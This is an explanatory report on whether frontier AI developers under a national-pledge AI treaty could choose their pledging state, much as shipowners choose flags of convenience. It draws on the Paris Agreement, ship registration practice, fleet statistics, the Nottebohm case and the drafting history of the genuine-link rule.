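# Flags of convenience, the genuine-link rule, and whether AI developers could choose the state that pledges for them

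## What is a pledging state, and why might an AI developer want to choose its own?

Several politicians and commentators have proposed that states handle advanced artificial intelligence somewhat as they handle climate change. Each state would make a national pledge about the AI work under its authority, and the other states would review how well it kept that pledge. Under such a treaty, some state would have to answer for each frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. That state would be the developer's pledging state. But a company can often change the state it legally belongs to, and states would probably pledge quite different things. Shipowners already have a similar choice. They can register a ship in almost any state, and many pick one for its low costs or light rules.

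### Pledge-and-review

Pledge-and-review is a treaty model in which each state sets its own commitment and reports on it for others to review. The best-known example is the *Paris Agreement*, the 2015 climate treaty under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Each party writes its own pledge, known as a nationally determined contribution, and every five years must submit a new one that goes further than the last. In between, the party reports its emissions and progress, and technical experts review the reports. Every five years, starting in 2023, the parties also assess their collective progress. A state that misses its own target faces no penalty. Article 15 requires the compliance committee to work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way, so most of the pressure on a state that falls behind has to come from publicity and the other parties.

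The model leaves a lot to each government. *The Paradox of Pledging*, a commentary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), points out that few rules govern what a climate pledge should contain and that nobody oversees the contents internationally. This freedom helped to bring states in. Under the earlier Kyoto Protocol, the parties negotiated binding targets together, and Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* argues that this probably kept out some large polluters, including the United States. The same freedom would have an awkward side effect for AI, because if each state may decide what to demand of the developers under its pledge, the demands will differ and developers will have a reason to prefer one state over another.

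### What states and companies have promised so far

As of November 2026 no AI treaty includes national pledges, though the idea has supporters. Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* recommends the Paris mix of voluntary commitments, regular updates and mutual pressure, with verification at its centre because AI is hard to check and software spreads easily. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that the UN should consider treating AI as it had treated climate change, and raised the possibility of a framework convention on AI safeguards, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The same month 22 political leaders endorsed a Finnish and Norwegian call for mandatory testing of frontier models and perhaps a new UN institution to set standards. The call is not binding, and Hindustan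 Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that neither the United States nor China had signed it. Those two countries matter most here because nearly all the leading developers are based there.

The Trump administration openly opposes anything that looks like global regulation. President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, and he repeated that position at a summit in Shenzhen in November, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. His agreements with President Xi of China are narrow. One is a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, which was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Another is an understanding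 to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. A treaty that let the United States write its own pledge would intrude on it far less than a global regulator would, but the administration has shown no interest in such a treaty.

One binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights, opened for signature in September 2024 but is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists only one, deposited by the European Union in May 2026. The convention also differs from a pledging system because its parties accept common principles instead of writing their own pledges. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that signing it gives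 a state no duty specific to general-purpose AI.

Most of today's promises about frontier AI therefore come from the companies. In the voluntary accord that Trump unveiled at the White House in September 2026, technology firms promised internal monitoring of their models, outside auditors and independent oversight by their boards, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. In November seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a common text about disclosing known risks and planning ways to interrupt their models. The French presidency announced the signatures but gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced models is closest to the Paris procedure because it has a reporting framework, but companies file those reports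 too.

Promises of this sort don't need a rule for assigning developers to states, because the company that signs is the one that keeps or breaks the promise. The promise still applies if the company moves its legal home to another country.

### Which state would answer for a developer?

In a national pledge, a government makes a promise about somebody else's conduct. A treaty built on such pledges needs an attribution rule, which determines the pledging state for each developer. Climate pledges can mostly use geography, since a power station's emissions are counted by the country where it stands, though this works badly for ships on international voyages. A frontier developer is harder to place, because it may incorporate in one state, make its decisions in a second, train its models in a third and sell them almost everywhere.

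A company's place of incorporation is the state under whose law its founders formed it, though the company may do little or no business there. Its seat of management is the place where its directors and senior executives actually make the main decisions. A company that controls another, usually by owning most of its shares, is the parent, and the company it controls is the subsidiary. The law generally treats the two as separate persons, so a parent in one state can own a subsidiary formed under the law of another. Whoever is at the top of this chain has ultimate control, meaning the power to direct the companies below.

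Suppose a developer's parent company, executives and engineers are all in the United States. It forms a subsidiary in a small state, transfers its models to that subsidiary on paper, and has the subsidiary rent a data centre in Brazil for the next round of training. The staff stay where they are. If the treaty goes by where the company that owns the models is incorporated, the small state is now the pledging state. If it goes by the seat of management or ultimate control, the pledging state is still the United States, and if it goes by the place of training, it is Brazil. A rule based on sales would point to dozens of states at once. The rented data centre is the most realistic part of this example. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions new American restrictions on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities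 can rent computing power.

Leaving each state to pick its own rule would not solve this, because two states might claim the same developer, or every state might have a reason to disclaim it. Parties to the Paris Agreement must avoid double counting, because when two states take credit for the same cut in emissions, the world's progress looks better than it is. In AI, it seems worse for a developer to be covered by no pledge, since it would then escape the treaty. A developer covered by two pledges would have the nuisance of meeting two sets of demands, though each government might also leave the supervision to the other.

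Governments are already making choices of this kind under the Council of Europe convention. When the EU ratified, it declared that it would apply the convention to private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available there or use them there. This covers a developer that sells its systems there, wherever it is legally based. Norway's declaration refers only to "activities of private actors", without specifying which ones.

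Chesterman (2021) took a more pessimistic view in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warning that it may be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any particular jurisdiction. But a treaty could attach its pledges to companies rather than systems, and a company always has at least a place of incorporation. However, a company may be able to change that place easily.

### When choosing a state pays

Domicile shopping means choosing a company's legal home for the rules that come with it. Writers on AI regulation have long expected something like it. Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, borrowed the phrase "jurisdictional arbitrage" from the world of hidden money and imagined a disinformation business split across borders. A holding company in Bermuda licenses an algorithm from an Irish firm, runs it in a leased Brazilian data centre and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. Tshilidzi Marwala,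 in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), argues more broadly that developers who find safety audits too burdensome in one country might move their work to another with fewer restrictions. Neither gives an example of a frontier developer doing so. Nussbaum conceded that the most effective systems belonged to large firms with much to lose from irresponsible behaviour, and he expected problems to arise as models became smaller and spread to less constrained organisations.

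A general warning about arbitrage does not tell us when a developer would actually gain by moving. For national pledges, shopping pays only if three things are true together:

1. The pledges differ in what they demand of developers.
2. The attribution rule turns on something that is cheap for the developer to change.
3. The whole move costs less than the compliance it avoids.

States are likely to demand different things of AI developers, for the same reasons that pledge-and-review appeals to governments. Their requirements already differ. The EU has a binding AI Act, while *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found no provisions on general-purpose AI in South Africa that met its test, after the government withdrew a draft national policy in April 2026. South Africa's president still signed the September call for control of frontier models, so a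 government's signature on a declaration is a poor guide to what it requires at home. Two similarly worded pledges can also differ in practice if only one government enforces its pledge. The extreme case is a state that stays outside the treaty, since it has pledged nothing.

How easily a developer could change its pledging state depends on how the drafters word the attribution rule. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes legal rules that rely on a proxy, an easily observed feature that stands in for the rule's real purpose. When the proxy fits badly, people can satisfy the wording and defeat the purpose. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that would enter an orbital path but come down before completing a circuit, so it was never in orbit in the required sense. A better-drafted ban came only in 1979.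 Place of incorporation could fail in a similar way as a proxy for the state best able to supervise the developer, because the developer could change it without changing how it builds models.

Registering in a new state may be cheap, but the move can also bring tax bills, nervous customers or an angry government at home. Suppose, with invented figures, that compliance costs a developer $200 million a year under its present pledging state and $20 million under another. Moving costs $50 million once, and the developer loses government contracts that earned it $100 million a year. It would still be $80 million a year better off and would recover the cost of moving in under eight months. If the lost contracts had earned it $200 million a year, it would be $20 million a year worse off, however easy the registration was.

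The figures also show that whether a move counts as "cheap" depends on the pledge. Few companies would relocate their headquarters to avoid filling in a report, but even a very expensive move might be worth making to avoid a pledge to halt all training above a certain size. An attribution rule that works under mild pledges could therefore fail under severe ones, where evasion would do the most harm.

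### The comparison with ships

This kind of choice has become routine in shipping. A merchant ship's flag state is the state that registers it and whose law and jurisdiction apply to it. Some states run open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships with few or no nationality conditions, and critics call the flag of such a state a flag of convenience. *Taming the Beast*, a law-review article on the subject, says that many ships therefore answer to states with which they have no connection and which have limited incentives to regulate them. The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but no treaty in force defines the term. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025), in *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’*, re-examines the law on the nationality of ships in light of the recent growth of the dark fleet, ships that hide their ownership or movements,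 often to evade sanctions.

Nussbaum compared AI directly with shipping, reasoning that if the owners of huge, easily tracked ships can escape regulation by choosing a flag, the owners of digital assets should find it easier still. This may not follow, because a frontier developer also has staff, data centres and a home government that may not want to let it leave. It is an open question whether such a developer could choose its pledging state as a shipowner chooses a flag. If it could, treaty drafters would need to know which attribution rule would be hardest to exploit.

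## How does a ship get a flag of convenience, and what does the owner gain?

No state governs the high seas, the part of the ocean beyond every country's coastal zones. The law of the sea therefore makes a ship's flag state, the state whose nationality the ship has, responsible for matters such as the crew's labour conditions and lifeboat inspections. Under Article 92 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the main treaty on the subject, a ship sails under one flag only, and its flag state has exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas.

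Another country's navy or inspectors therefore normally need the flag state's permission to board. The convention allows a few exceptions. A warship may board a foreign merchant ship it reasonably suspects of piracy, slave trading or unauthorised broadcasting, and a coastal state may chase a ship onto the high seas if the chase began in its own waters. States can agree to further exceptions by treaty, and the local government has its own powers over ships in port. For most of a long voyage, though, the flag state is the only government with general authority over the ship.

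Any navy may board a ship that has no nationality, and no government will speak up for it. The British government's *Shipping fleet statistics* (2026) states that every merchant ship must have a country of registration. Article 91 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea tells each state to set its own conditions for granting nationality to ships, subject only to the "genuine link" requirement. Article 90 allows even a state without a coast to have a fleet, and landlocked Mongolia runs its ship registry from an office in Singapore.

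### Registering a ship, step by step

Suppose a Greek family buys a ten-year-old bulk carrier that flies Panama's flag and wants to switch it to Liberia's. A firm in Cyprus will manage the ship and hire a Filipino crew. Such an arrangement is ordinary. Greek owners keep 88% of their tonnage under foreign flags, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025), the UN trade and development agency's yearly survey. Cyprus Mail's *What the world’s biggest ship registry could mean for Cyprus* (2026) reported that companies in Cyprus manage more than a fifth of the ships whose owners hire an outside manager.

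The family begins by forming a company. According to the legal reference service i-law, the owner of a seagoing Liberian ship must be "a citizen or national of Liberia". A company formed under Liberian law counts as a national, so the family can meet this condition without anyone moving to Liberia. The new company will own only this ship, and the family's other ships belong to other companies. If the ship causes an oil spill, people with claims against the owner will usually find a company with a single asset.

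The company then applies to the registry with proof of ownership, details of the ship's size and type, and evidence of insurance. The ship can have been built in any country, but it must normally measure more than 500 net tons (a measure of the space for cargo and passengers). The owner of a smaller ship can apply for a waiver. The Liberian Registry's *Vessel Registration* page offers applications by email without original documents, a same-day response and "instant registration".

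A ship must give up its old flag before it can have a new permanent one. *Permanent Registration*, published by Singapore's maritime authority (MPA), requires an owner to show that the previous registry has closed its entry for the ship, usually with a deletion certificate. Singapore also refuses any ship that its last registry struck off for failing to meet mandatory requirements. The law of the sea does little to restrict the change. Article 92 forbids a ship to switch flags during a voyage or a port call, except in the case of a real change of ownership or of registry.

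The ship must also be examined by a surveyor, who usually works for a classification society. These societies are private bodies, such as Lloyd's Register or DNV, that set technical standards for hulls and machinery and check ships against them. Most flag states also authorise them to carry out the inspections that the safety and pollution treaties require, and to issue the certificates. The shipowner chooses the society and pays its fees. A flag state that supervises the societies properly can therefore meet many of its technical duties with few surveyors of its own.

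If the papers are in order, the registry issues a provisional certificate and the ship can sail. In Singapore this certificate lasts at most one year and cannot be extended, according to MPA's *Provisional Registration*, so the owner must supply the missing documents before it expires. Liberia gives its provisional certificate the same legal status as the permanent one, so the ship can start earning money before the paperwork is finished. From then on the company pays the registry an annual charge based on tonnage and keeps the ship's safety certificates up to date, but the ship never has to visit Liberia.

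Four governments have some connection with the ship. Greece can tax the family, Cyprus can regulate the management firm, and the Philippines can set terms for recruiting its sailors. But on the high seas, jurisdiction over the ship itself belongs to Liberia, which has the weakest practical connection of the four. If the attribution rule went by place of incorporation, an AI developer could try to choose its state in much the same way, by moving its models to a paper subsidiary there.

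A real ship can have ties to even more countries. When the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, its owner was Japanese, its operator Taiwanese, its manager German and its crew Indian, and it flew Panama's flag. Panama investigated the accident as flag state, but Egypt, which owns the canal, held the ship there until July, when the owner and insurers settled a claim for compensation.

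### What the owner gains

Low tax was one of the original attractions. An open registry typically charges a fee based on the ship's size and does not tax income from international voyages, so the owner pays no more in a very profitable year than in a bad one. This advantage has shrunk because Greece, Britain, Germany and other shipowning countries now offer their own taxes based on tonnage instead of profit. The owner's home country may also tax the income when the owner brings it home.

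Crew costs often matter more. Many traditional registries require some of the officers or crew to be citizens, or apply national wage agreements, while an open registry lets the owner hire almost anywhere. The US Maritime Administration estimated in 2011 that an American-flag ship cost about 2.7 times as much to operate as a comparable foreign-flag ship, and crew wages made up most of the difference. The United States is an extreme case because its rules on citizen crews are strict. An owner leaving a more flexible European registry would save much less.

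A change of flag also changes the law on board, including the rules on manning, working hours and discipline. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have ratified the main safety and pollution treaties, so the written standards differ less than critics sometimes suggest. But registries differ in how strictly they enforce those standards, and safety records vary widely among open registries. A lax registry benefits an owner who wants to run a poorly maintained ship, but it is of little use to the owner of a new gas carrier.

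Some owners want to hide their identity. The register may name only the one-ship company, whose shares belong to a second company in another country, with a lawyer acting as director of both. Anyone trying to find the person who profits must then get information from several places, each with its own secrecy rules. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026) leaves ships under 1,000 gross tons (a measure of enclosed volume) out of its ownership figures because their true owners are not always known. Owners can also have honest reasons for secrecy, such as keeping a purchase from competitors, but it is valuable to someone evading sanctions too.

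Speed and access to finance are the less controversial benefits of a flag of convenience. A ship earns nothing while it waits for a certificate. Lenders want a mortgage that courts will recognise in any port where the lender might seize the ship, and the Liberian registry records mortgages by email. For many large owners, these services are probably a better reason to choose a leading open registry than any gap in its rules.

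### The state's fees, and the firms that run registries

The registry state gains mainly by earning money from ships it did not have to build, finance or crew. allAfrica's *Liberia Widens Lead As World's Top Ship Registry* (2026) cites an estimate that maritime revenue would bring Liberia's budget about $30 million in 2026. Liberia had 6,167 ships on its register in September, so this is roughly $4,900 a ship, or less than ten cents per gross ton. The figure per ship is only a rough guide, because maritime revenue may include more than registration fees, and owners also pay for services whose fees do not go to the Liberian treasury. Still, a charge that a shipowner would barely notice can matter to a poor country's budget.

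Liberia collects this money, but a private company, the Liberian International Ship and Corporate Registry (LISCR), runs the registry under the supervision of the Liberia Maritime Authority. LISCR was formed in Delaware, according to Chambers' *Shipping 2026* (2026), and its head office is in Virginia, near Washington. It also keeps Liberia's register of companies, so the Greek family in the example could form its Liberian company and register its Liberian ship through the same American firm.

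The Marshall Islands has a similar arrangement with International Registries, Inc., another private firm in Virginia, which has supported its ship and company registers since 1990. The state still grants the nationality and keeps the treaty duties that come with it, so The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026), a column by a shipping-industry executive, overstates the firm's legal position by calling it the "owner" of the registry. The mistake is understandable, because the staff a shipowner deals with all work for the contractor.

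Panama kept its registry in government hands. PortNews' *Marshall Islands overtakes Panama to become No 2 ship registry by tonnage* (2026) reported that Belisario Porras, a Panamanian maritime lawyer, gave this as one reason for the registry's recent decline. He argued that a state-run registry struggled to compete with privately managed rivals. A private operator has good reason to answer emails at night and open offices near its customers. It also has a reason not to annoy them, because owners can move their ships to another registry. But a registry that accepts too many bad ships risks losing its good customers, who don't want extra inspections in port.

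A small state with no AI expertise could offer to answer for a developer and hire a foreign contractor to read the developer's safety reports, much as Liberia hires LISCR. Whether the other states would accept such supervision would depend on the treaty.

### Panama, Honduras and Liberia

Shipowners used foreign flags long before open registries existed. The modern system developed in Central America between the two world wars, largely to suit American companies. In 1922 an American line moved two passenger liners to the Panamanian flag, which let it keep serving alcohol during Prohibition. Panama's open registry dates from 1925. In Honduras the main customer was the United Fruit Company, which registered banana ships there.

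War and politics brought Panama more ships. In 1935, after the Nazis had gained power in the free city of Danzig, Standard Oil of New Jersey moved tankers from Danzig's flag to Panama's. After war broke out in 1939, American law kept ships under the American flag out of the war zones around Europe, but the US government let some owners switch to Panama's flag so that they could carry supplies to Britain.

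Liberia entered the market after the Second World War. Edward Stettinius, a former US secretary of state, set up a company to develop business in Liberia, and his associates worked with American oil and shipping interests on a maritime law that the Liberian legislature passed in 1948. The first ship joined in 1949. Greek owners and American oil companies soon registered ships there, and by the late 1960s Liberia had the largest merchant fleet in the world. The registry worked from offices in the United States, so it could keep registering ships through the civil wars that began in 1989. LISCR took over its management in 2000.

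Seafarers' unions objected almost from the start, since an owner who changed flag could also replace a union crew with a cheaper one. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) began a campaign against flags of convenience in 1948. In December 1958 it organised a four-day boycott of ships under the flags of Panama, Liberia, Honduras and Costa Rica. American owners called these "flags of necessity", arguing that they could not compete if they paid American wages. The US government had some sympathy for the owners because its defence planners expected to be able to requisition the ships in a war.

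American unions also argued in court that US labour-relations law should cover the crews of Honduran-flag ships owned by a subsidiary of United Fruit. In 1963 the US Supreme Court ruled that it did not, even though the American parent company ultimately controlled the ships. The court reasoned that Congress could have chosen to regulate the ships but had not clearly done so, and that the flag state usually governs a ship's internal affairs.

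The dispute made it necessary to say which flags were flags of convenience. A British government inquiry into shipping, chaired by Lord Rochdale, listed six common features in 1970:

1. The state lets foreigners own or control the ships on its register.
2. Owners can join easily, often through a consulate abroad, and can leave when they like.
3. The state charges little or no tax on the ships' income, and relies on fees based on tonnage.
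4. It is a small power that has no need of so many ships itself, but the fees make a real difference to its income.
5. Owners may freely hire foreign crews.
6. The state has neither the power nor the administrative machinery to impose rules on the ships, and may not wish to control the companies.

The first five features still describe the big open registries fairly well. The sixth is more doubtful now that these registries employ professional managers and surveyors, and UNCTAD leaves it out of its definition of an open register.

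The ITF uses a simpler test. It treats a ship as sailing under a flag of convenience when its real ownership and control lie in a different country from its flag. Taken literally, this would include a well-run Greek ship under the French flag, so the federation also keeps a list of more than 40 registries that it considers flags of convenience. The Rochdale features describe what a state offers, but drafters of an AI treaty could instead follow the ITF and compare the state that pledges for a developer with the place from which the developer is ultimately controlled.

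### How much of the world fleet uses open registries?

Three flags lead the market by deadweight tonnage, the weight a ship can carry. The table covers ships of at least 100 gross tons. The 2025 shares and 2026 tonnages come from UNCTAD. Liberia's 2026 share comes from a Cyprus Mail report on UNCTAD's latest review, and the other two 2026 shares were calculated from the tonnages.

| Flag state | Share of world tonnage, January 2025 | Deadweight tons, January 2026 | Share of world tonnage, January 2026 |
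|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 17.4% | 447 million | 17.7% |
| Panama | 15.2% | 350 million | about 13.9% |
| Marshall Islands | 12.5% | 318 million | about 12.6% |

Together the three had about 44% of the world's carrying capacity at the start of 2026, slightly less than a year earlier.

Published estimates of open registries' combined share of the world fleet range from about 55% to over 70%, mostly because they count different things. The lower figure comes from the Institute of Shipping Economics and Logistics (ISL), a German research institute. Its *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* (2025) puts the ten largest open registries at 1.30 billion deadweight tons. UNCTAD's table for January 2025 supports a total of about this size, since Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Malta and the Bahamas alone make up 52.6%.

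One of the higher figures comes from the International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association. The chamber attributed about 70% of the world fleet to the ten largest flag states, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). It describes only five of those as open registries, and the rest include China, Japan and Greece. UNCTAD credits the same ten flags with 76.7% of deadweight tonnage, so "over 70%" is a fair figure for the largest flags but misleading as the share held by open registries.

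Another 70% figure, from UNCTAD, is the share of tonnage that flies a foreign flag, meaning one other than that of the owner's country. This is closer to the ITF's test, but it also includes ships in registries that the chamber does not class as open, such as a Japanese-owned ship under the flag of Singapore. On this evidence, open registries have somewhat more than half of the world's tonnage, and foreign flags of every kind have about 70%.

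Owners also change flags in large numbers. Panama's register shrank 15% in eight months, from 230.5 million gross tons at the end of 2025 to 196 million by September 2026, according to Clarksons data cited by allAfrica. The Marshall Islands overtook it on that measure. Panama had been removing sanctioned ships and turning away older tankers and bulk carriers, so some of the lost ships did not leave by choice. But others left because of a quarrel over ports on the Panama Canal, after which Chinese authorities scrutinized Panamanian-flag ships more closely. Some Chinese leasing companies then refused to finance new ships unless the owner moved vessels to another flag.

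## Where did the genuine-link rule come from, and what does it say?

Treaties have required a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state since 1958. The rule seems to forbid open registries, yet they have existed alongside it for most of their history. Since the 1890s, lawyers had wanted ships to have some real tie to their flag, but the word "genuine" almost certainly came from a court case about a German businessman who changed his nationality at the start of the Second World War.

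### A new nationality in eleven days

In *Nottebohm, Liechtenstein v. Guatemala* (1955), the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, had to decide whether Liechtenstein could bring a claim on behalf of a man who had only slight ties to the country when he became its national. Friedrich Nottebohm came from Hamburg and moved to Guatemala in 1905, aged 23. He joined his brothers' firm, which had interests in trade, banking and plantations, and became its head in 1937. He remained a German national, sometimes returned to Germany on business, and visited a brother in Liechtenstein a few times.

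Nottebohm travelled to Europe in the spring of 1939. On 9 October, just over a month after Germany invaded Poland, his lawyer applied for Liechtenstein nationality. The law there normally required three years' residence but allowed exceptions, and Nottebohm asked for one without saying what made his case special. He agreed to pay 25,000 Swiss francs to the commune of Mauren, 12,500 to the state and a yearly tax of 1,000, and to deposit another 30,000 as security. He took the oath of allegiance on 20 October. Early in 1940 he returned to Guatemala with his new passport and went back to running the firm. At his request, Guatemalan officials changed his entry in the register of foreigners to show his new nationality.

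Guatemala later entered the war against Germany. In October 1943 its authorities arrested Nottebohm at the request of the United States and handed him to American forces, who interned him for two years and three months without a trial. In 1944, while he was still a prisoner, Guatemala began 57 legal proceedings to take his property without compensation. It refused to let him back in after his release, so he settled in Liechtenstein in 1946. Five years later Liechtenstein sued Guatemala for the return of the property, or about 6.5 million Swiss francs in its place, and for damages for the arrest and expulsion.

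### What the Court decided

Liechtenstein relied on diplomatic protection, a state's right to bring a claim against another state for wronging one of its nationals. Guatemala replied that it did not have to treat Nottebohm as a Liechtenstein national. In April 1955 the International Court of Justice agreed by eleven votes to three and rejected the claim. It therefore never considered whether Guatemala had treated him lawfully.

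The majority accepted that each state decides under its own law who its nationals are, but held that international law determines whether another state must respect that decision when it faces a claim. They drew on cases about people with two nationalities, where tribunals had preferred the nationality that better matched the facts of the person's life, such as where he lived, where he had his main interests and family, and whether he took part in public life. Nationality, the majority wrote, rests on "a genuine connection of existence, interests and sentiments". Nottebohm had no home or business in Liechtenstein when he applied, and he showed no intention of settling there. The judges concluded that he had wanted to exchange the nationality of a country at war for that of a neutral one.

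The Court held only that Liechtenstein could not rely on Nottebohm's nationality to bring this claim against Guatemala. It expressly declined to consider whether Liechtenstein had followed its own law. Nor did it decide whether any state other than Guatemala had to recognise the nationality, or whether Guatemala had to recognise it for other purposes. It also did not hold that the nationality was void, and this distinction would matter for a ship. A ship whose nationality was void would have no flag state, and any navy could board it, but a ship could carry on trading under the same flag if one state merely refused to let its flag state bring a claim.

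### The dissents, and the Commission's later view

In his dissent, Judge Read objected that neither government had argued for the link test. He also thought the cases on dual nationality were irrelevant. When two states claim the same person, a tribunal has to choose between them, and comparing the person's ties to each is a sensible way to do so. But Nottebohm had lost his German nationality when he acquired a new one, so there was no choice to make. Read wanted nationality to depend on objective tests that officials could easily apply. He pointed out that some countries had hundreds of thousands or even millions of citizens abroad, many of whom had never set foot in their home state.

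The dissenters also disputed how the majority applied its own test. By the time of the judgment, Nottebohm had spent nine of the fifteen and a half years since his naturalisation in Liechtenstein and fewer than four in Guatemala. Judge Klaestad noted that Guatemala took some of the property under a law of 1949, when Nottebohm had already lived in Liechtenstein for three years, so he had a link by then if one was necessary.

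Paul Guggenheim, the judge Liechtenstein appointed for the case, made what seems the most serious criticism, that the ruling left Nottebohm with no state that could claim on his behalf. The majority had weighed his ties with Liechtenstein against his ties with Guatemala, but he was not a Guatemalan national, and Guatemala would not have brought a claim against itself.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law, later took much the same view as the dissenters. Article 4 of its 2006 articles on diplomatic protection allows a state to protect a person who has acquired its nationality under its own law, provided that the way he acquired it was "not inconsistent with international law". The state does not have to prove a genuine link, and anyone who challenges the nationality has the burden of proof. In its commentary on the articles,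 the Commission treated Nottebohm as a decision about a man with very weak ties to the state making the claim and very strong ties to the state defending it. It warned that a strict link test would deprive millions of people of protection, because so many now live far from their country of nationality.

These articles are not a treaty, and they do not overturn the 1955 judgment. But they leave the law of the sea in an odd position, because the Commission that helped write the genuine link into the rules for ships declined, fifty years later, to require one for people.

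### Malta's sale of citizenship

A 2025 judgment by the EU's highest court might look like a revival of the link test. Malta had been offering citizenship to investors. Coudron's *Not yours to sell* puts the minimum price at €1.31 million, made up of €600,000 for the government, a home worth at least €700,000 (or a long lease) and a €10,000 donation to a Maltese charity or similar body. The European Commission took Malta to court, complaining that the scheme naturalised people with no real link to the country, according to Agence Europe's *Malta’s citizenship by investment programme is contrary to EU law*.

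The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Malta. In its press release, *Union citizenship* (2025), the court described nationality as a relationship of "solidarity, good faith and the reciprocity of rights and duties", much as the judges in The Hague had referred to "reciprocal rights and duties" in 1955. But the EU court objected to the sale of citizenship. It held that a member state may not grant citizenship in return for payments or investments fixed in advance, and that doing so endangered the trust between members. The court's adviser, Advocate General Anthony Collins, had earlier concluded that the Commission had failed to prove that EU law requires a genuine link, as the BBC's *Malta's golden passport scheme breaks EU law, top court rules* reported.

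The ruling rests on the EU treaties, so it does not restore the Nottebohm test for the rest of the world. But it shows why governments care when another state grants nationality too easily. A Maltese citizen is automatically an EU citizen and may live in any of the other member states, which had no say in Malta's decision. Ship registration also binds other states, which must respect the flag state's jurisdiction on the high seas. Yet the law of the sea has no rule against selling a flag as such, and registries openly compete on price.

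### From persons to ships

The International Law Commission had been working on the nationality of ships for several years before the Nottebohm judgment. In 1951 J. P. A. François, the Dutch lawyer who prepared its drafts on the law of the sea, argued that a flag state would find it hard to regulate a ship properly if neither the owner nor the crew had a real connection with that state. Churchill and Hedley (2000) traced what happened next in *The Meaning of the “Genuine Link” Requirement*. They wrote the study for the ITF, the union federation that opposes flags of convenience, but took the drafts and votes from UN records.

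François referred to an 1896 proposal by the Institute of International Law, a private society of lawyers, that a ship should fly a state's flag only if nationals or a national company owned more than half of it. He also compared the nationality of ships with that of individuals. The Commission adopted the comparison in 1955, reasoning that a state's rules for ships, like its rules for naturalising people, should not differ too much from those of most other states.

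Its draft of that year let each state set its own conditions for registration. But other states would have to recognise a private ship's nationality only if it met one of these tests:

1. Nationals of the flag state, or people who legally and actually lived there, owned more than half of the ship.
2. A partnership owned more than half of it, and most of the partners with personal liability were nationals or residents of that kind.
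3. A company formed under the flag state's law, with its registered office there, owned more than half of it.

The Commission also considered requiring the captain and some of the crew to be nationals of the flag state. It dropped the idea because some states did not have enough trained sailors.

The company test would have made the whole list easy to evade. The Greek family in the earlier example owned its bulk carrier through a Liberian company, and a registered office can be little more than an address. The ship would probably have passed even with no Liberian investors, managers or sailors.

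The Commission then asked governments for comments. The Netherlands doubted that detailed rules would work and suggested simply requiring a "genuine connection" between ship and state. Britain wanted recognition to depend on whether the flag state effectively exercised jurisdiction and control. The International Court of Justice had by then decided the Nottebohm case, and Churchill and Hedley have little doubt that the word "genuine" came from it.

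In 1956 the Commission abandoned its list of criteria because national practice varied too much for a short list to cover, and because it thought the list would not prevent abuse. The new draft, Article 29, still let each state set its own conditions, but it required a genuine link "for purposes of recognition of the national character of the ship by other States". This closely followed the reasoning in Nottebohm that a state could grant nationality as it liked but could not insist that other states accept it without such a link. The draft did not define the link. Some members wondered whether anything so imprecise was worth including, but the majority "preferred a vague criterion to no criterion at all".

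### The words that governments deleted

Governments took up the draft at a UN conference in Geneva in 1958. Traditional maritime states, including Norway, France and the Netherlands, considered the link essential and wanted to define it in more detail. Others, including Liberia, Panama, the United States, Greece and India, thought it unnecessary, inappropriate or too vague. Guatemala sided with this second group, although it had won the Nottebohm case three years earlier with an argument similar to the one for the link.

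Much of the dispute concerned the words about recognition. Critics could not see how a state could have the right to set its own conditions if every other state could reject the outcome. They also asked whether a ship would become stateless if another state refused to recognise its flag, and whether that state's navy could board it. Without an agreed definition, each government would have to apply its own idea of a genuine link, so the same ship might have a nationality in one port but not in another.

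In committee, Liberia proposed deleting the words and lost by 39 votes to 13, with six abstentions. The full conference then approved the deletion by 30 votes to 15, with 17 abstentions, which removed the only consequence that the draft attached to the lack of a genuine link.

Delegates also added a duty of control, proposed by Italy with an addition from France. The committee approved it by 34 votes to 4, and the full conference then adopted the whole article unanimously. Article 5 of the 1958 Convention on the High Seas lets each state set its conditions for registration and gives ships the nationality of the flag they are entitled to fly. It then says that "there must exist a genuine link between the State and the ship" and that, in particular, the flag state must "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control in administrative, technical and social matters" over its ships.

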